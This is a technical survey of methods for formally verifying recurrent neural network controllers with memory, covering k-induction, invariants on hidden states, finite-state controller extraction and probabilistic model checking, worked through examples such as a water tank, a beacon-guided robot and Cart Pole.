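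For the tank, setting k = 1 gives the same proof attempt as using the range alone, which fails. With k = 2, the proof succeeds. The tank could reach level 9 only if the second good state were (8, fill), but no step leads to that state because arriving at level 8 always sets m to "drain". Likewise, no step leads to (2, drain) at the other end.

The extra steps help only if the controller overwrites an impossible memory value within k steps. Suppose the robot that remembers a beacon reading could hover before the wall for any length of time. The solver could start it one step from the wall at altitude 1.5 with w = 1.5, let it hover for k − 1 steps and then fly it into the wall. No k would be large enough to prove safety, even though the robot can never be in that starting state in a real run, where w always differs from the altitude by exactly one.

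Some controllers need retraining before the method works. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes a network with two hidden layers of 256 units that steers a spacecraft toward a goal. For many regions, the check found counterexamples at every k tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft moved steadily away from the goal and turned round only after many steps. The researchers changed the reward to favour moving toward the goal and retrained the network. The checks then succeeded with a median k of 3 and a maximum of 12.

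### Bounds on memory in place of unrolling

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, used invariants to avoid unrolling a recurrent network. They turn each memory value into an ordinary input and add another input t for the time step. The solver analyses this single copy, with each memory value m confined between two lines:

α·(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ β·(t − 1)

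In the paper's small example, the network computes m′ = ReLU(m + o) and outputs m′, where m is the memory at the start of step t and the input o is between −3 and 3. The candidate invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1). The factor is t − 1 because the memory is zero at the first step, so the invariant holds at t = 1. Each step preserves it, since m′ is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. The output is therefore at most 15 in the first five steps and cannot reach 16.

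The output can actually reach 18 at the sixth step. The invariant holds for all time, but its bound grows over time, so it proves the property only up to a time limit. Jacoby and colleagues include such a limit, T, in every query.

With one memory unit, a binary search finds the slope β. If a step can break the bound, the slope must rise, and if the bound is too loose to prove the property, the slope must fall. With several units, the slopes depend on each other. Suppose one unit computes m₁′ = ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − o) with the same inputs, and m₂ can be as large as 2(t − 1). The bound m₁ ≤ β·(t − 1) survives a step only if

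β·(t − 1) + 2(t − 1) + 3 ≤ β·t, or β ≥ 2t + 1

The required slope grows with the time limit, from 7 for three steps to 361 for 180. Jacoby and colleagues say that a slope of 8 fails in this example with a limit of three steps, but it fails only from the fourth step on. Their tool uses a MILP solver to choose all the slopes in a layer together, with constraints for every step up to T. This is still much easier than unrolling, because each MILP problem covers one layer instead of the whole network.

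The tests used speaker-recognition networks of about 220 units, with one or two recurrent layers of two, four or eight memory units each. The tool checked whether changing each input value by at most 0.01 could make the runner-up speaker overtake the top one. With T between 2 and 20, it proved this impossible in 1,919 of 2,850 queries, or 67%, and left the other 931 unresolved. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. The tool succeeded less often as T grew, because the lines bounding the memory values kept rising while the real values typically did not.

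On a smaller network with T = 180, the method took 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues reached the 24-hour time limit. Zhang and Xu describe the same trade-off, in which invariants scale better than unrolling but accumulated over-approximation can make the result inconclusive.

These experiments involve no environment, so the inputs vary freely within their limits, whereas a controller's observations depend on its earlier actions. The template also bounds each memory unit separately, so it cannot express a condition such as "at level 8, the memory is drain".

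Hosseini and Lomuscio used invariants to verify recurrent controllers in a closed loop, and they present their method as the first sound way to prove that such a controller always keeps the system in a safe set. Their algorithm computes every action the network could take after any sequence of observations from the safe set, then checks that none of these actions leads out of the set from any state in it. The check would fail on the tank because "fill" and "drain" are both possible actions, and it would test "fill" at level 8. The method suits systems in which every action the policy ever takes is safe from every state in the set. They published no experiments with it.

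### Memory that fades

For some recurrent layers, bounds on memory that hold for all time follow from a short formula. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study layers such as Mamba and minGRU, in which each memory value follows

h′ = a·h + u

Here a is the fraction of the old memory that the layer keeps and u is what it adds. The layer computes both from its recent inputs without reading h. Suppose a lies within a distance aᵣ of a centre a_c, and u within uᵣ of u_c, and a never exceeds some a_max below 1. Then an interval with this centre and radius is closed under every step:

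c = u_c / (1 − a_c), r = (aᵣ·|c| + uᵣ) / (1 − a_max)

For example, if a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and u is between 0.9 and 1.1, then c = 2 and r = 0.75, which gives the interval from 1.25 to 2.75. A memory that starts at 0 is outside this interval, so the first of the three conditions fails. Extending the interval down to 0 fixes this, and updates still cannot take the memory outside it. Similarly, for whole networks, Xie and Alanwar have one certificate that covers an input block repeated any number of times, including none, and a tighter one that covers only the limit of infinitely many repetitions.

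Intervals can also fail on a memory that fades. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two memory values p and q and an input o between −ε and ε:

p′ = 0.6·(p + q) + o/2

q′ = 0.6·(q − p) + o/2

Each step rotates the pair and shrinks its length by about 15% before adding the input, so the length never exceeds 4.7ε. But interval arithmetic treats p and q as unrelated, so the interval for each value grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and its radius is over 22,000ε after 50 steps. A disk is closed under this update, but no finite box is. They also construct an LSTM whose memory settles while its computed bounds stay at least 0.94 wide, however small the input range.

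Xie and Alanwar study sequence classifiers rather than controllers. Their bounds would also hold for a policy with such layers, whatever the environment does, as long as the observations stay in range. A verifier could use these bounds as the starting range for the memory, but it would still have to relate the memory to the environment.

### Searching from both ends

Hosseini and colleagues search for an invariant over joint states, so they can in principle find conditions like the tank's. They search in two ways at once.

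The minimal search begins with the starting states and adds everything reachable after one step, then two, and so on. If a step adds nothing new, the collected states form the smallest invariant. The maximal search begins with every joint state, including those with impossible memories, and computes where they can lead after each step. If every state reached after t steps satisfies the property, only the earlier steps from the real starting states remain to be checked.

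For the tank, the minimal search ends after twelve steps, when the pair (5, fill) recurs. For the maximal search, suppose the tank has levels 0 to 10 and the pump cannot move the level outside that range. The highest level that any pair can produce is 10 after one step, 9 after two and 8 after three, and the lowest level rises in the same way. Three steps are enough because the controller quickly corrects a wrong memory.

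The minimal search can miss simple proofs. For example, if x′ = x/2 and x starts at 1, every step produces a new value and the search never closes, but it closes immediately if x may start anywhere from 0 to 1. A verifier could therefore try again with a larger set of starting values, since a proof for the larger set also covers the original one.

Over-approximation cannot invalidate a proof found this way, although it makes the search for loops unreliable. However, the printed algorithm only checks the property on the states after each step, never on the starting states.

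### Cart Pole

Hosseini and colleagues tested the search on Cart Pole, in which a cart must balance a pole by pushing left or right. The policy receives the cart's position and the pole's angle but not the velocity of either, so it needs memory. The property requires the cart to stay within one unit of the centre and the pole's angle never to exceed a given bound. As printed, it limits the angle on one side only, so a pole falling the other way would not violate it. The search went up to nine steps, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

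| Recurrent layers | Bound π/40 | Bound π/30 | Bound π/20 | Bound π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 16 units | violated, under 3 s | violated, under 3 s | violated, under 3 s | violated, under 3 s |
| one of 32 units | minimal invariant at step 3, 41 s | timeout | ended at step 8, 7,571 s | timeout |
| two of 16 units | proved, about 10 s | proved, about 5 s | proved, about 9 s | proved, about 12 s |

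The second and third policies both have 32 recurrent units, but verifying one took seconds, while most attempts to verify the other ran out of time. The number of units is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a policy is to verify.

The results for the single layer of 32 units can't all be right. The minimal search collects the same states whatever the angle bound is, so if the collection closed at step 3 for π/40, it should have done so for the other bounds too. An invariant that keeps the angle below π/40 also keeps it below π/10. Either the proof for π/40 is wrong, or the three other queries missed an answer that was available after three steps. Numerical tolerance in the solver could explain the difference, since the test for closure compares sets of real numbers, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

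The proofs for the two-layer policy have no such conflict. They are notable because they cover runs of any length for a trained recurrent controller. They apply to a version of Cart Pole that replaces the trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear approximations.

### Why no method settles every case

To prove that the problem without a time limit is undecidable, Hosseini and colleagues use a simple environment in which the policy's action becomes the next state, and the policy observes that state. The policy is a recurrent ReLU network with exact arithmetic, which can simulate any computer program. It can store a list of bits of any length as the digits of one number. Dividing the number makes room for a new digit at the front, and multiplying brings the next digit out. An algorithm that could always determine whether the network's output ever exceeds a threshold could also determine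 whether any given program ever halts, which no algorithm can do.

This argument does not require the policy to have memory. The environment in the proof returns each action as the next observation, so a memoryless network could store its number in the environment. Hosseini and colleagues point out that an earlier proof for memoryless agents is flawed because it builds a discontinuous function out of continuous pieces, but its conclusion still follows from the argument here.

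The theorem rules out a general method, but particular policies can still be proved safe, as the tank and the two-layer Cart Pole policy were. It also doesn't apply to a policy with finitely many memory states in a finite environment, where the minimal search must eventually close. Real networks have finite memory because their numbers have limited precision, but ten 32-bit hidden units have 2³²⁰ possible combined values, so this rarely helps in practice.

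A more practical obstacle is that a safe system may have no invariant that linear inequalities can describe. Suppose a memory of two numbers starts at (1, 0) and follows

p′ = 0.6·p − 0.8·q

q′ = 0.8·p + 0.6·q

This rotates the point (p, q) around a circle of radius 1 by an angle that never returns it to an earlier position, so it comes arbitrarily close to every point on the circle. Since p never exceeds 1, it always stays below a safety limit of 1.1. But a set with straight edges, such as a polygon around the circle, can't be used as an invariant to prove this, because the rotation carries its corners outside it, no matter how many edges it has. The condition p² + q² ≤ 1 is an invariant, but checking it requires a solver for polynomial arithmetic.

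### What each memory value says about the hidden state

An invariant for a controller with memory has to relate the controller's memory to the state it cannot observe. Pan and colleagues build their method around this relation. Their tool, Verena, constructs controllers and produces a proof that each one is safe, but it does not check controllers that have already been trained.

Their memory-based strategy has an initial memory value, an update rule and an action rule. The memory includes the latest observation, so the action rule needs no other input. An epistemic support relation Ψ(m, s) states which environment states s are possible when the memory is m. A second condition, Φ(m), picks out the memory values from which the strategy can stay safe forever. The two together form a certificate if

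- the initial memory satisfies Φ, and Ψ allows every starting state with it
- whenever Φ(m) and Ψ(m, s) hold, s is safe
- whenever Φ(m) and Ψ(m, s) hold and the strategy takes a step, Φ and Ψ also hold for the new memory and the new state

For a fixed strategy, Φ(m) ∧ Ψ(m, s) is a two-part inductive invariant. It holds at every start and excludes bad states, and if it holds before a step, it holds after it.

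The robot with the beacon stores w = y + b, its altitude plus the unknown bias. From the beacon on, the support relation is

(b = +1 ∧ y = w − 1) ∨ (b = −1 ∧ y = w + 1)

Every vertical move changes w and y by the same amount, so a step preserves the relation. The target interval for w at the wall is again 1 to 2. At horizontal position x, with the wall at 7, the robot has 7 − x moves left and can change w by at most one in each. It can still reach the target interval exactly when

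x − 6 < w < 9 − x

This is Φ between the beacon and the wall. At the beacon, w must lie between −5 and 8, which always holds because readings range from −1 to 7. The limits narrow to −2 and 5 at position 4 and to 0 and 3 at position 6, and one more move brings w between 1 and 2. The robot's steering rule keeps w within the limits as they narrow, so every run satisfies Φ from the beacon on.

A step also preserves the looser relation w − 1 ≤ y ≤ w + 1, but this relation doesn't exclude collisions. For any w, it allows altitudes spanning two units, and each door is only one unit high, so it can't be used to prove any target interval safe. The tank's range, by contrast, excludes every bad state, but a step can lead out of it.

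### How Verena finds the relation

Verena first explores all histories up to a small number of steps and computes the set of environment states possible after each one. It then looks for sets with the same form. For example, the altitude may be 1.5 − 1 or 1.5 + 1 after one reading, and 2.5 − 1 or 2.5 + 1 after another. Verena replaces the number that differs with a variable, which becomes the memory w, and the common form becomes the support relation.

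In the second phase, Verena starts with the set of all memory values that the relation allows. It repeatedly removes values from which no action can guarantee that the next memory stays in the set. When no more can be removed, the remaining values form the invariant Φ. If no suitable initial memory remains, Verena explores longer histories and tries again.

The relation can be more complicated than an interval. In the congestion control task with jitter, the sender learns only one round later whether the network lost its data. Verena's memory holds a confirmed lower bound on the bandwidth, the rate of the latest probe, and a marker showing that the probe's result is pending. Under the relation, the bandwidth is at most the probed rate if a hidden loss flag is set, and above that rate otherwise.

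Pan and colleagues tested Verena on 30 tasks with real-valued states and actions, in drone flight, robot navigation, landing and congestion control. It solved 29, with a median time of 15.6 seconds and a maximum of 218. For 19 or 20 of these, it produced a controller and a proof that it is safe. For the rest, it proved that no safe controller exists. The controllers needed a median of two memory variables besides the current observation, and at most seven. Verena failed on one congestion control task because the solver could not eliminate the quantifiers ("for every", "there is") from a formula.

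When the learned memory was replaced with a window of the last one, two or three observations, Verena solved only 12 of the 30 tasks at each window length. A window of two observations was enough for all 15 further tasks, which have finitely many actions. With the learned memory kept but the support relation reduced to "the state is safe", Verena solved 6 of all 45 tasks instead of 44.

Verena isn't guaranteed to finish, and its current version handles only linear arithmetic. Because Verena itself chooses the memory, its results also don't show how hard it would be to find a support relation for a memory learned in training.

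### Applying a support relation to a trained policy

For a trained policy, the action and update rules are already fixed, which makes part of the work easier. Verena has to ask whether there is an action that works for every possible observation. With a fixed network, the solver only has to look for one step that breaks the relation:

Φ(m) ∧ Ψ(m, x) ∧ Step ∧ ¬(Φ(m′) ∧ Ψ(m′, x′))

If the network uses ReLU units and the two conditions are piecewise-linear, this is an ordinary SMT or MILP query containing one copy of the network.

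Someone would first have to find out how the hidden vector relates to the environment. One approach would be to record hidden vectors and environment states during simulated runs, fit a relation to them and have the solver search for a step that breaks it. The relation needs tightening if that step begins in a state that no run reaches, but if a real run reaches that state, the relation is false and needs loosening.

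The relation would also have to tolerate errors. Suppose a trained network stores the beacon reading as a weighted sum v of its hidden units. Its error is at most 0.1 at the beacon, and each later step adds at most 0.02. With the robot at position x, the relation becomes

|v − (y + b)| ≤ 0.1 + 0.02·(x − 1)

At the wall the error is at most 0.22, so the network must bring v to between 1.22 and 1.78 instead of between 1 and 2. If the wall were 20 steps from the beacon, the permitted error would reach 0.5 and no value of v would be provably safe. A controller that runs indefinitely therefore needs either its memory or new observations to correct its errors. The proof must also include conditions on any other hidden units that affect v. Otherwise the solver could choose values for them that break the relation in one step.

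## Replacing the learned policy with a small finite-state controller

The robot with the beacon stores its reading as a real number, and Pan and colleagues' tool Verena can construct memories of that kind, but eight memory values would be enough for this task. All readings lie between −1 and 7, so the controller only has to remember which of the eight unit-length intervals in that range contains the reading. For each interval, it makes a fixed change in altitude. For example, after a reading between 4 and 5 it descends three units, which brings w between 1 and 2 at the wall. The largest change is five units, so the robot's six moves are enough.

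A finite-state controller has explicit rules and finitely many memory values, called nodes. The tank controller with "fill" and "drain" is an example. If such a controller can replace a trained recurrent network, the verifier can list the nodes instead of working out which hidden vectors can occur. People can also read the rules if there are few enough of them. If the controller runs in place of the network, the proof covers the program in use.

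### Two tables and a product

A finite-state controller has a starting node and two tables. The action table gives an action for each node and observation, and the update table gives the next node.

In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a mouse in a maze. Three passages lead down from a corridor of five cells, one at each end and one in the middle. Each passage is two cells long, and there is cheese below the middle one. The mouse starts in an unknown passage cell and sees only which directions are open. All six passage cells look the same ("blue"), and so do the two corridor cells between the passages ("yellow"). The left end of the corridor is "green", the middle "white" and the right end "cyan".

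The mouse needs memory because it must first go up a blue passage and later go down one, and because the two yellow cells call for opposite moves. Two nodes are enough:

| Node | Action | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up on blue, left on yellow or cyan | 1 if the next observation is green or white, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | right on green or yellow, down on white or blue | 1 |

With n for the node, the tables become two if-then-else constraints:

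a = ite(n = 0, ite(o = blue, up, left), ite(o = green ∨ o = yellow, right, down))

n′ = ite(n = 1 ∨ o′ = green ∨ o′ = white, 1, 0)

They take the place of the Act and Update constraints, and the rest of the one-step formula stays the same.

If the environment is also finite, a program can list the pairs of environment state and node that can occur in the combined system, called the product. The maze has 11 cells besides the cheese and the traps, so with two nodes there are 22 pairs. Across the six possible starts, the mouse visits 13 of these pairs before it reaches the cheese. It is never in a side passage while the controller is at node 1, which would make it go down and miss the cheese.

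These rules follow the paper's description of the controller, but the printed update table also switches to node 1 on blue. The mouse sees blue as soon as it enters the maze, so with that table it would never go up. The printed decision tree for the update has the same mistake. Listing the product would reveal it immediately, since the side passages would then occur with node 1.

### What probabilities add

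In most of this literature the environment is a POMDP with known probabilities, and the controller may also choose at random. The requirement is then a limit on a probability. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) give the probability of a step from the pair (x, n) to the pair (x′, n′) as

update(n′ | n, o) · Σₐ act(a | n, o) · P(x′ | x, a)

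The sum runs over all actions. The product is now a Markov chain, a system that moves to its next state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. In this form, the controller picks its next node independently of the action. To remember which random action it took, a controller needs an update rule that also takes the action as an input.

Suppose the tank's sensor fails to notice level 8 one time in ten and reads "mid" instead. The memory then stays at "fill" and the tank overflows on the next step. Suppose also that whenever the tank has drained to level 2, an operator switches it off for good with probability one half. Let v be the probability of an eventual overflow from (7, fill). With probability 0.1 the tank overflows on this cycle. With probability 0.9 it drains to level 2, and in half of those cases it later returns to (7, fill). Therefore

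v = 0.1 + 0.45·v

and v = 2/11, or about 18%. In general there is one linear equation per pair, and probabilistic model checkers such as Storm and PRISM can solve these systems for millions of pairs.

The equations are no longer linear if the controller's own probabilities are unknown. Suppose the controller may switch from "fill" to "drain" with some probability p on every "mid" reading, and the solver has to choose p. If f₅ and f₆ are the overflow probabilities when filling at levels 5 and 6, and d₆ is the one when draining at level 6, then

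f₅ = (1 − p)·f₆ + p·d₆

Both p and f₆ are unknown, so the formula needs polynomial arithmetic, which takes a lot of computation. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) shows that finding a randomised controller is equivalent to choosing the unknown probabilities in a Markov chain, and just as hard. If the unknown controller is deterministic, the products disappear and the equation becomes a choice between f₅ = f₆ and f₅ = d₆, which linear arithmetic can express with an "or".

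A solver can prove an upper bound without computing the exact probabilities. It only has to find non-negative values such that a violation has value 1 and every other pair's value is at least the probability-weighted average over its successors. For the tank this means v ≥ 0.1 + 0.45·v. The value 0.2 satisfies the inequality, because the right side is then 0.19, so the tank overflows with probability at most 20%. This follows by induction on the probability of an overflow within the first k cycles. For k = 0 it is 0. If it is at most 0.2 for some k, then for k + 1 it is at most 0.1 + 0.45 · 0.2 = 0.19. It is therefore at most 0.2 for every k, and so is the probability of an eventual overflow.

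Reversing the inequality does not give a valid lower bound. The original tank, with a perfect sensor and no operator, cycles through twelve pairs forever and never overflows. Each pair has only one successor, so the reversed inequality only requires each value to be at most the next one. Assigning 1 to all twelve pairs satisfies this, which would wrongly imply that the tank is certain to overflow. Setting the value to 0 for every pair from which an overflow is impossible fixes the problem. From each remaining pair, the run then eventually reaches either an overflow or a pair with value 0, so the pairs in a loop can no longer satisfy the inequality with values that are too high.

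This matters for any requirement that sets a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal. If the controller is still unknown, the pairs that can reach the goal depend on which controller the solver chooses, so the formula has to track them. One way is to give each pair with a positive value a whole-number rank and require it to have a possible successor with a lower rank that is either the goal or another pair with a positive value. Without such a constraint, the solver could return a controller that waits forever, along with values that falsely indicate it almost always succeeds.

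### Extracting nodes from a hidden vector

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) combined extraction, checking and retraining in a single loop. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) extended the method. The policy is an LSTM trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. It learns from example runs of a policy that can see the full environment state.

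A small network added to the learned policy compresses each hidden vector to B numbers and rounds each one to −1, 0 or 1. This gives at most 3ᴮ combinations, and those that occur in simulated runs become the controller's nodes. The same runs supply the update table, and the policy's output layer supplies the action probabilities for each node and observation.

The update table has no row for a combination of node, action and observation that never comes up in simulation, but the model still has to define what happens there. If the model omits the step, it may also omit a violation, as with the tank sensor that has no reading at level 7.

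PRISM or Storm then computes the probability that the controller meets the requirement. If the probability is too low, the checker's results show which pairs are responsible, and the method measures how random the controller's choices are there. Nearly uniform choices suggest that the network has not learned what to do, so the method trains it further on data from those states. Definite but bad choices suggest that the controller has too few nodes, so the method increases B. The method uses no SMT or SAT solver and supports any finite number of memory nodes.

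The small example has three starting states that look identical and are equally likely. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches the target with probability 1/3. Its choices are not random, so the method adds a node. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the 90% requirement.

The main test is a square grid that an agent must cross without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. On a 4 × 4 grid, the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.92 after 160 seconds of computation, while the solver PRISM-POMDP needed 1,035 seconds to find a policy with at least 0.93. On a 5 × 5 grid, PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory, while the extracted controller reached 0.95 in 312 seconds, including 206 for training and about 2 for checking the Markov chain. On the largest grid the method could handle, 30 × 30, the controller reached 0.97 after 17 hours, using a network trained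 on runs from a 10 × 10 grid. The results table lists about 4 million states for the 30 × 30 grid, about five times the 30⁴ = 810,000 that the paper's formula gives.

Both papers say that the extracted policies are within 2% of the optimum, but their tables show larger gaps. On a slippery 4 × 4 grid, Carr and colleagues report 0.80 for the basic method and 0.90 for PRISM-POMDP. On the 5 × 5 version of RockSample, where a rover can test a rock before deciding whether to drill it, the controller earned 15.0 and a conventional solver earned 19.2. The policy that generates the training runs can see which rocks are good, so on its own it would never test any. Carr and colleagues therefore forced it to check the closest rock from time to time, a workaround they call far from optimal. The result for the 10 × 10 obstacle grid is uncertain, because the 2020 paper gives 0.90 and the 2021 paper gives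 0.85, although both list the same running time to the hundredth of a second.

### Lexpop: reinforcement learning first, extraction second

Hudák and colleagues' tool, Lexpop, trains its recurrent network by reinforcement learning, using a fast simulator of the POMDP. It then treats the network as a black box and records only observations and actions. Lexpop can build a controller from these records in two ways. The first uses an existing algorithm called Alergia, which arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches if the policy behaves in statistically similar ways after them. The second trains another network to imitate the policy, with a fixed number of nodes as its only memory. Lexpop then runs this network on every combination of node and observation to fill in both of the controller's tables.

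The second method lets the user set the controller's size more precisely than rounding does. Adding a number to Carr and colleagues' compressed vector triples the number of possible nodes, whereas Lexpop's user can ask for exactly one more node.

Storm evaluates the finished controller, again without an SMT or SAT solver. Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with Saynt, a solver that searches for finite-state controllers directly, and allowed about 30 minutes per task. Higher values are better on every task, and the values for the last three tasks are probabilities of reaching a goal.

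| Task | Environment states | Saynt | Lexpop's network, simulated | Lexpop's three-node controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

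The network's values are estimates from 512 simulated runs per policy, while the controller's values come from the equations for the whole Markov chain. A controller with three nodes keeps most of the network's performance on these tasks. Saynt is still clearly better on rocks-16, where the network had learned a poor policy.

Lexpop can also look for one controller that works across a whole family of environments. It repeatedly finds the environment in which the current controller does worst and adds that environment to the training set. On a drone task with 3,200 variants, the worst-case probability of success was 0.59, compared with 0.01 for the earlier method rfPG. The comparison somewhat favors Lexpop, because rfPG was so slow on this task that Hudák and colleagues had to restrict it to a single node.

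### Making the tables readable

A three-node controller can still be far too large to read. On the evade-n17 task, which has 158,000 observations, its action table alone can require 474,000 entries.

Azeem and colleagues replace each table with a decision tree that tests named features of the observation, such as whether the mouse can go left. To support memory, they give each controller node one tree for actions and one for memory updates. They keep splitting until every leaf has a single output, so the trees reproduce the original controller exactly wherever it can be used, and any proof about the controller also holds for the trees. A decision tree is a nested if-then-else term, so it can go straight into an SMT formula. Converting the tables to trees needs no solver or model checker, although an SMT-based search produced some of the original controllers.

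On one set of benchmarks, the trees for updates were on average 13.5 times smaller than the tables, and the trees for actions were 1.7 times smaller. On a second set, the factors were 5.5 and 1.7. The update tables shrink more because they depend on both the current observation and the next one, which gives them many more rows. For the first set, computing the controllers took 94 minutes, and building all the trees then took less than 6 minutes.

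In one case study, a rover with limited fuel crosses a 6 × 6 grid. The tables have 50 rows for actions and 555 for updates. Under the rules in the trees, the rover first goes south, east, north to the wall and west to the wall, and repeats this until it reaches a second refuelling station. It then switches to another node and goes south as far as it can, then east to the goal. Azeem and colleagues note that a person still had to work out that the first set of rules means "going in circles".

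### Letting a solver choose the controller

A solver can fill in the controller's tables directly, without extracting them from a network. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák et al., AAAI 2026) combines the solver Z3 with the probabilistic model checker Storm. Z3 chooses the table entries, and Storm calculates how well the resulting controller performs. The method is called SAT-Modulo-PMC, although Z3 is an SMT solver.

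Storm can rule out many controllers at once. When Z3 has fixed only some entries, Storm computes the best result possible if the remaining choices were free, even allowing different actions in states that look the same. No real controller with those fixed entries can do better, so if this result is below the required threshold, none of them can meet it.

In the paper's example, a beetle on a grid of coloured tiles must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. Suppose Z3 assigns north to yellow, west to blue and south to red. Storm finds that the beetle can reach neither its target nor a red tile. Z3 can therefore discard every controller that moves the beetle north on yellow and west on blue, whatever it does on red.

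The designer can add further constraints, such as requiring the controller to be representable as a decision tree of a given size. The controller may also have to work in every environment in a set. In that case, Z3 searches for an environment in which the current candidate fails and uses it to exclude that candidate.

The method supports memory if the designer fixes the number of nodes in advance. With n nodes, it makes n copies of each environment state and observation, so a memoryless policy on the larger model corresponds to an n-node controller on the original. Heck and colleagues used the method to solve 262 of 372 benchmarks, with a 30-minute limit on each. A single SMT query containing all the equations in linear arithmetic solved only 92. The specialised tool PAYNT-AR supports 188 of the benchmarks. It solved 129 of these, and the new method solved 131.

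Extra nodes are expensive, as the detailed results that Heck and colleagues give for a small benchmark called 4x3-95 show:

| Nodes | Possible controllers | Time to find one that meets a threshold | Time to prove that none meets a stricter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 0.6 s | 1.7 s |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁹ | 11 s | 16 s |
| 3 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 238 s | 709 s |
| 4 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | not solved | not solved |

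The proofs in the last column apply only to controllers with that number of nodes, and a larger controller might still meet the threshold. In another benchmark, a two-node controller had to avoid obstacles in every environment in a set. The solver found a decision tree with 15 tree nodes and proved that none of the smaller sizes it tried would work.

### The proof covers the copy, not the network

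With extraction, the proof concerns a different program from the one that was trained, and Carr and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not carry over directly to the network. Close agreement between the two in simulation isn't enough to extend the guarantees. If a situation arises in one run out of 10,000, for instance, 1,000 simulated runs have about a 90% chance of missing it, and the network may behave quite differently from the extracted controller in that situation.

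In principle, a solver could prove that the two always agree. Someone would have to assign each node n a region Rₙ of hidden vectors. For every node n and observation o, with a* and n* as the table's action and next node, the solver would then check

h ∈ Rₙ ∧ Act(o, h, a) ∧ Update(o, h, h′) ∧ (a ≠ a* ∨ h′ ∉ Rₙ*)

If the network's initial vector lies in the starting node's region and none of these formulas has a solution, the network and the controller always take the same actions, so a proof about one also applies to the other. The regions form an inductive invariant, and each query needs only one copy of the network. Neither Carr and colleagues nor Hudák and colleagues attempt this. The method would require a deterministic policy and a network that the solver can handle. Carr and colleagues' LSTM does not qualify unless someone encloses it between linear bounds.

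A simpler answer is to deploy the extracted controller and discard the network. The network then serves only to find a good controller, so the network's behaviour in rare situations no longer matters.

Replacing the network with a small controller can reduce performance. The loss is small in the table of Lexpop's results, but on a task with 7,056 variants of an environment, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. To find out why, Hudák and colleagues trained the same kind of imitation without restricting its memory to a few nodes, and it performed as well as the original network. The loss therefore came from the limited memory rather than poor imitation.

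Allowing more nodes makes the product larger. The Alergia controllers, which had 4 to 20 nodes on average in the single-environment tests, took up to six times as long to verify as the three-node ones. A controller that has to be more precise can also need more nodes. If the doors in the robot's wall were 0.1 units high instead of 1, the controller would need eighty intervals instead of eight. To remember two such numbers independently, it could need 80² = 6,400 nodes.

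The methods of Carr et al. and Hudák et al. also assume finitely many observations and a model of the environment with known probabilities. A policy like the one for Lunar Lander receives positions and angles as real numbers, so these would first have to be sorted into finitely many groups. The model checker would also need a finite version of the lander's physics, and its results would apply only to that version.

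## Estimating how often remembered histories lead to a bad action

Marzari and Marchesini's RNN-ProVe, published in May 2026, estimates the percentage of possible memories that make a recurrent policy choose a bad action in a given situation. It does not change the trained network or attempt a proof.

### The case for measuring

Verifiers that bound each entry of the hidden vector separately enclose the feasible hidden states in a box, which usually also contains many infeasible ones.

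For example, suppose a network's two hidden units store the last two water levels, a (newer) and b (older), both between 0 and 10. If the level changes by at most 1 per step, a and b never differ by more than 1, and such pairs fill only 19% of the square of possible values. Suppose also that the policy acts dangerously only when a exceeds b by more than 2. A solver searching the whole square finds a violation, but it is spurious because no real run reaches those values. Random sampling from the square would also mislead, because it would put the violation rate at about 32%.

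Marzari and Marchesini also object to yes-or-no answers, which are the same for a policy that fails after one memory in a million and one that fails after half of all memories. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues made this argument for networks without memory in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023). Of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, 34 violate one standard property, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which of the 34 is worst.

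The exact percentage is hard to compute. The 2023 study proved that counting the violating inputs of a feedforward network is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists, as in NP. The result carries over to recurrent policies because, when the observation is fixed and only one step matters, the hidden vector is the network's input, and measuring the violating part of the box is the same counting problem. Marzari and Marchesini therefore estimate the percentage.

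### From recorded runs to a percentage

RNN-ProVe works in four steps:

1. While the policy trains, record pairs of environment state and hidden vector.
2. Train a classifier, a second small network, to predict whether a given hidden vector is feasible in a given environment state.
3. Pick an environment state, which fixes the observation. Draw random hidden vectors from the whole box and keep those the classifier accepts.
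4. Run the policy on that observation with each accepted vector, and compute the share of bad actions.

In the water-level example, a perfect classifier would reject 81% of the draws, and the violating share of the rest would be zero.

The recorded runs include the agent's exploratory moves during training. In the paper's navigation tasks, the agent always starts in the same corner and the obstacles never move, so the finished policy follows a single path if every move succeeds and it always takes its highest-scoring action. The percentage therefore mostly describes what the policy would do after detours it would not make on its own, for instance if something pushed it off course.

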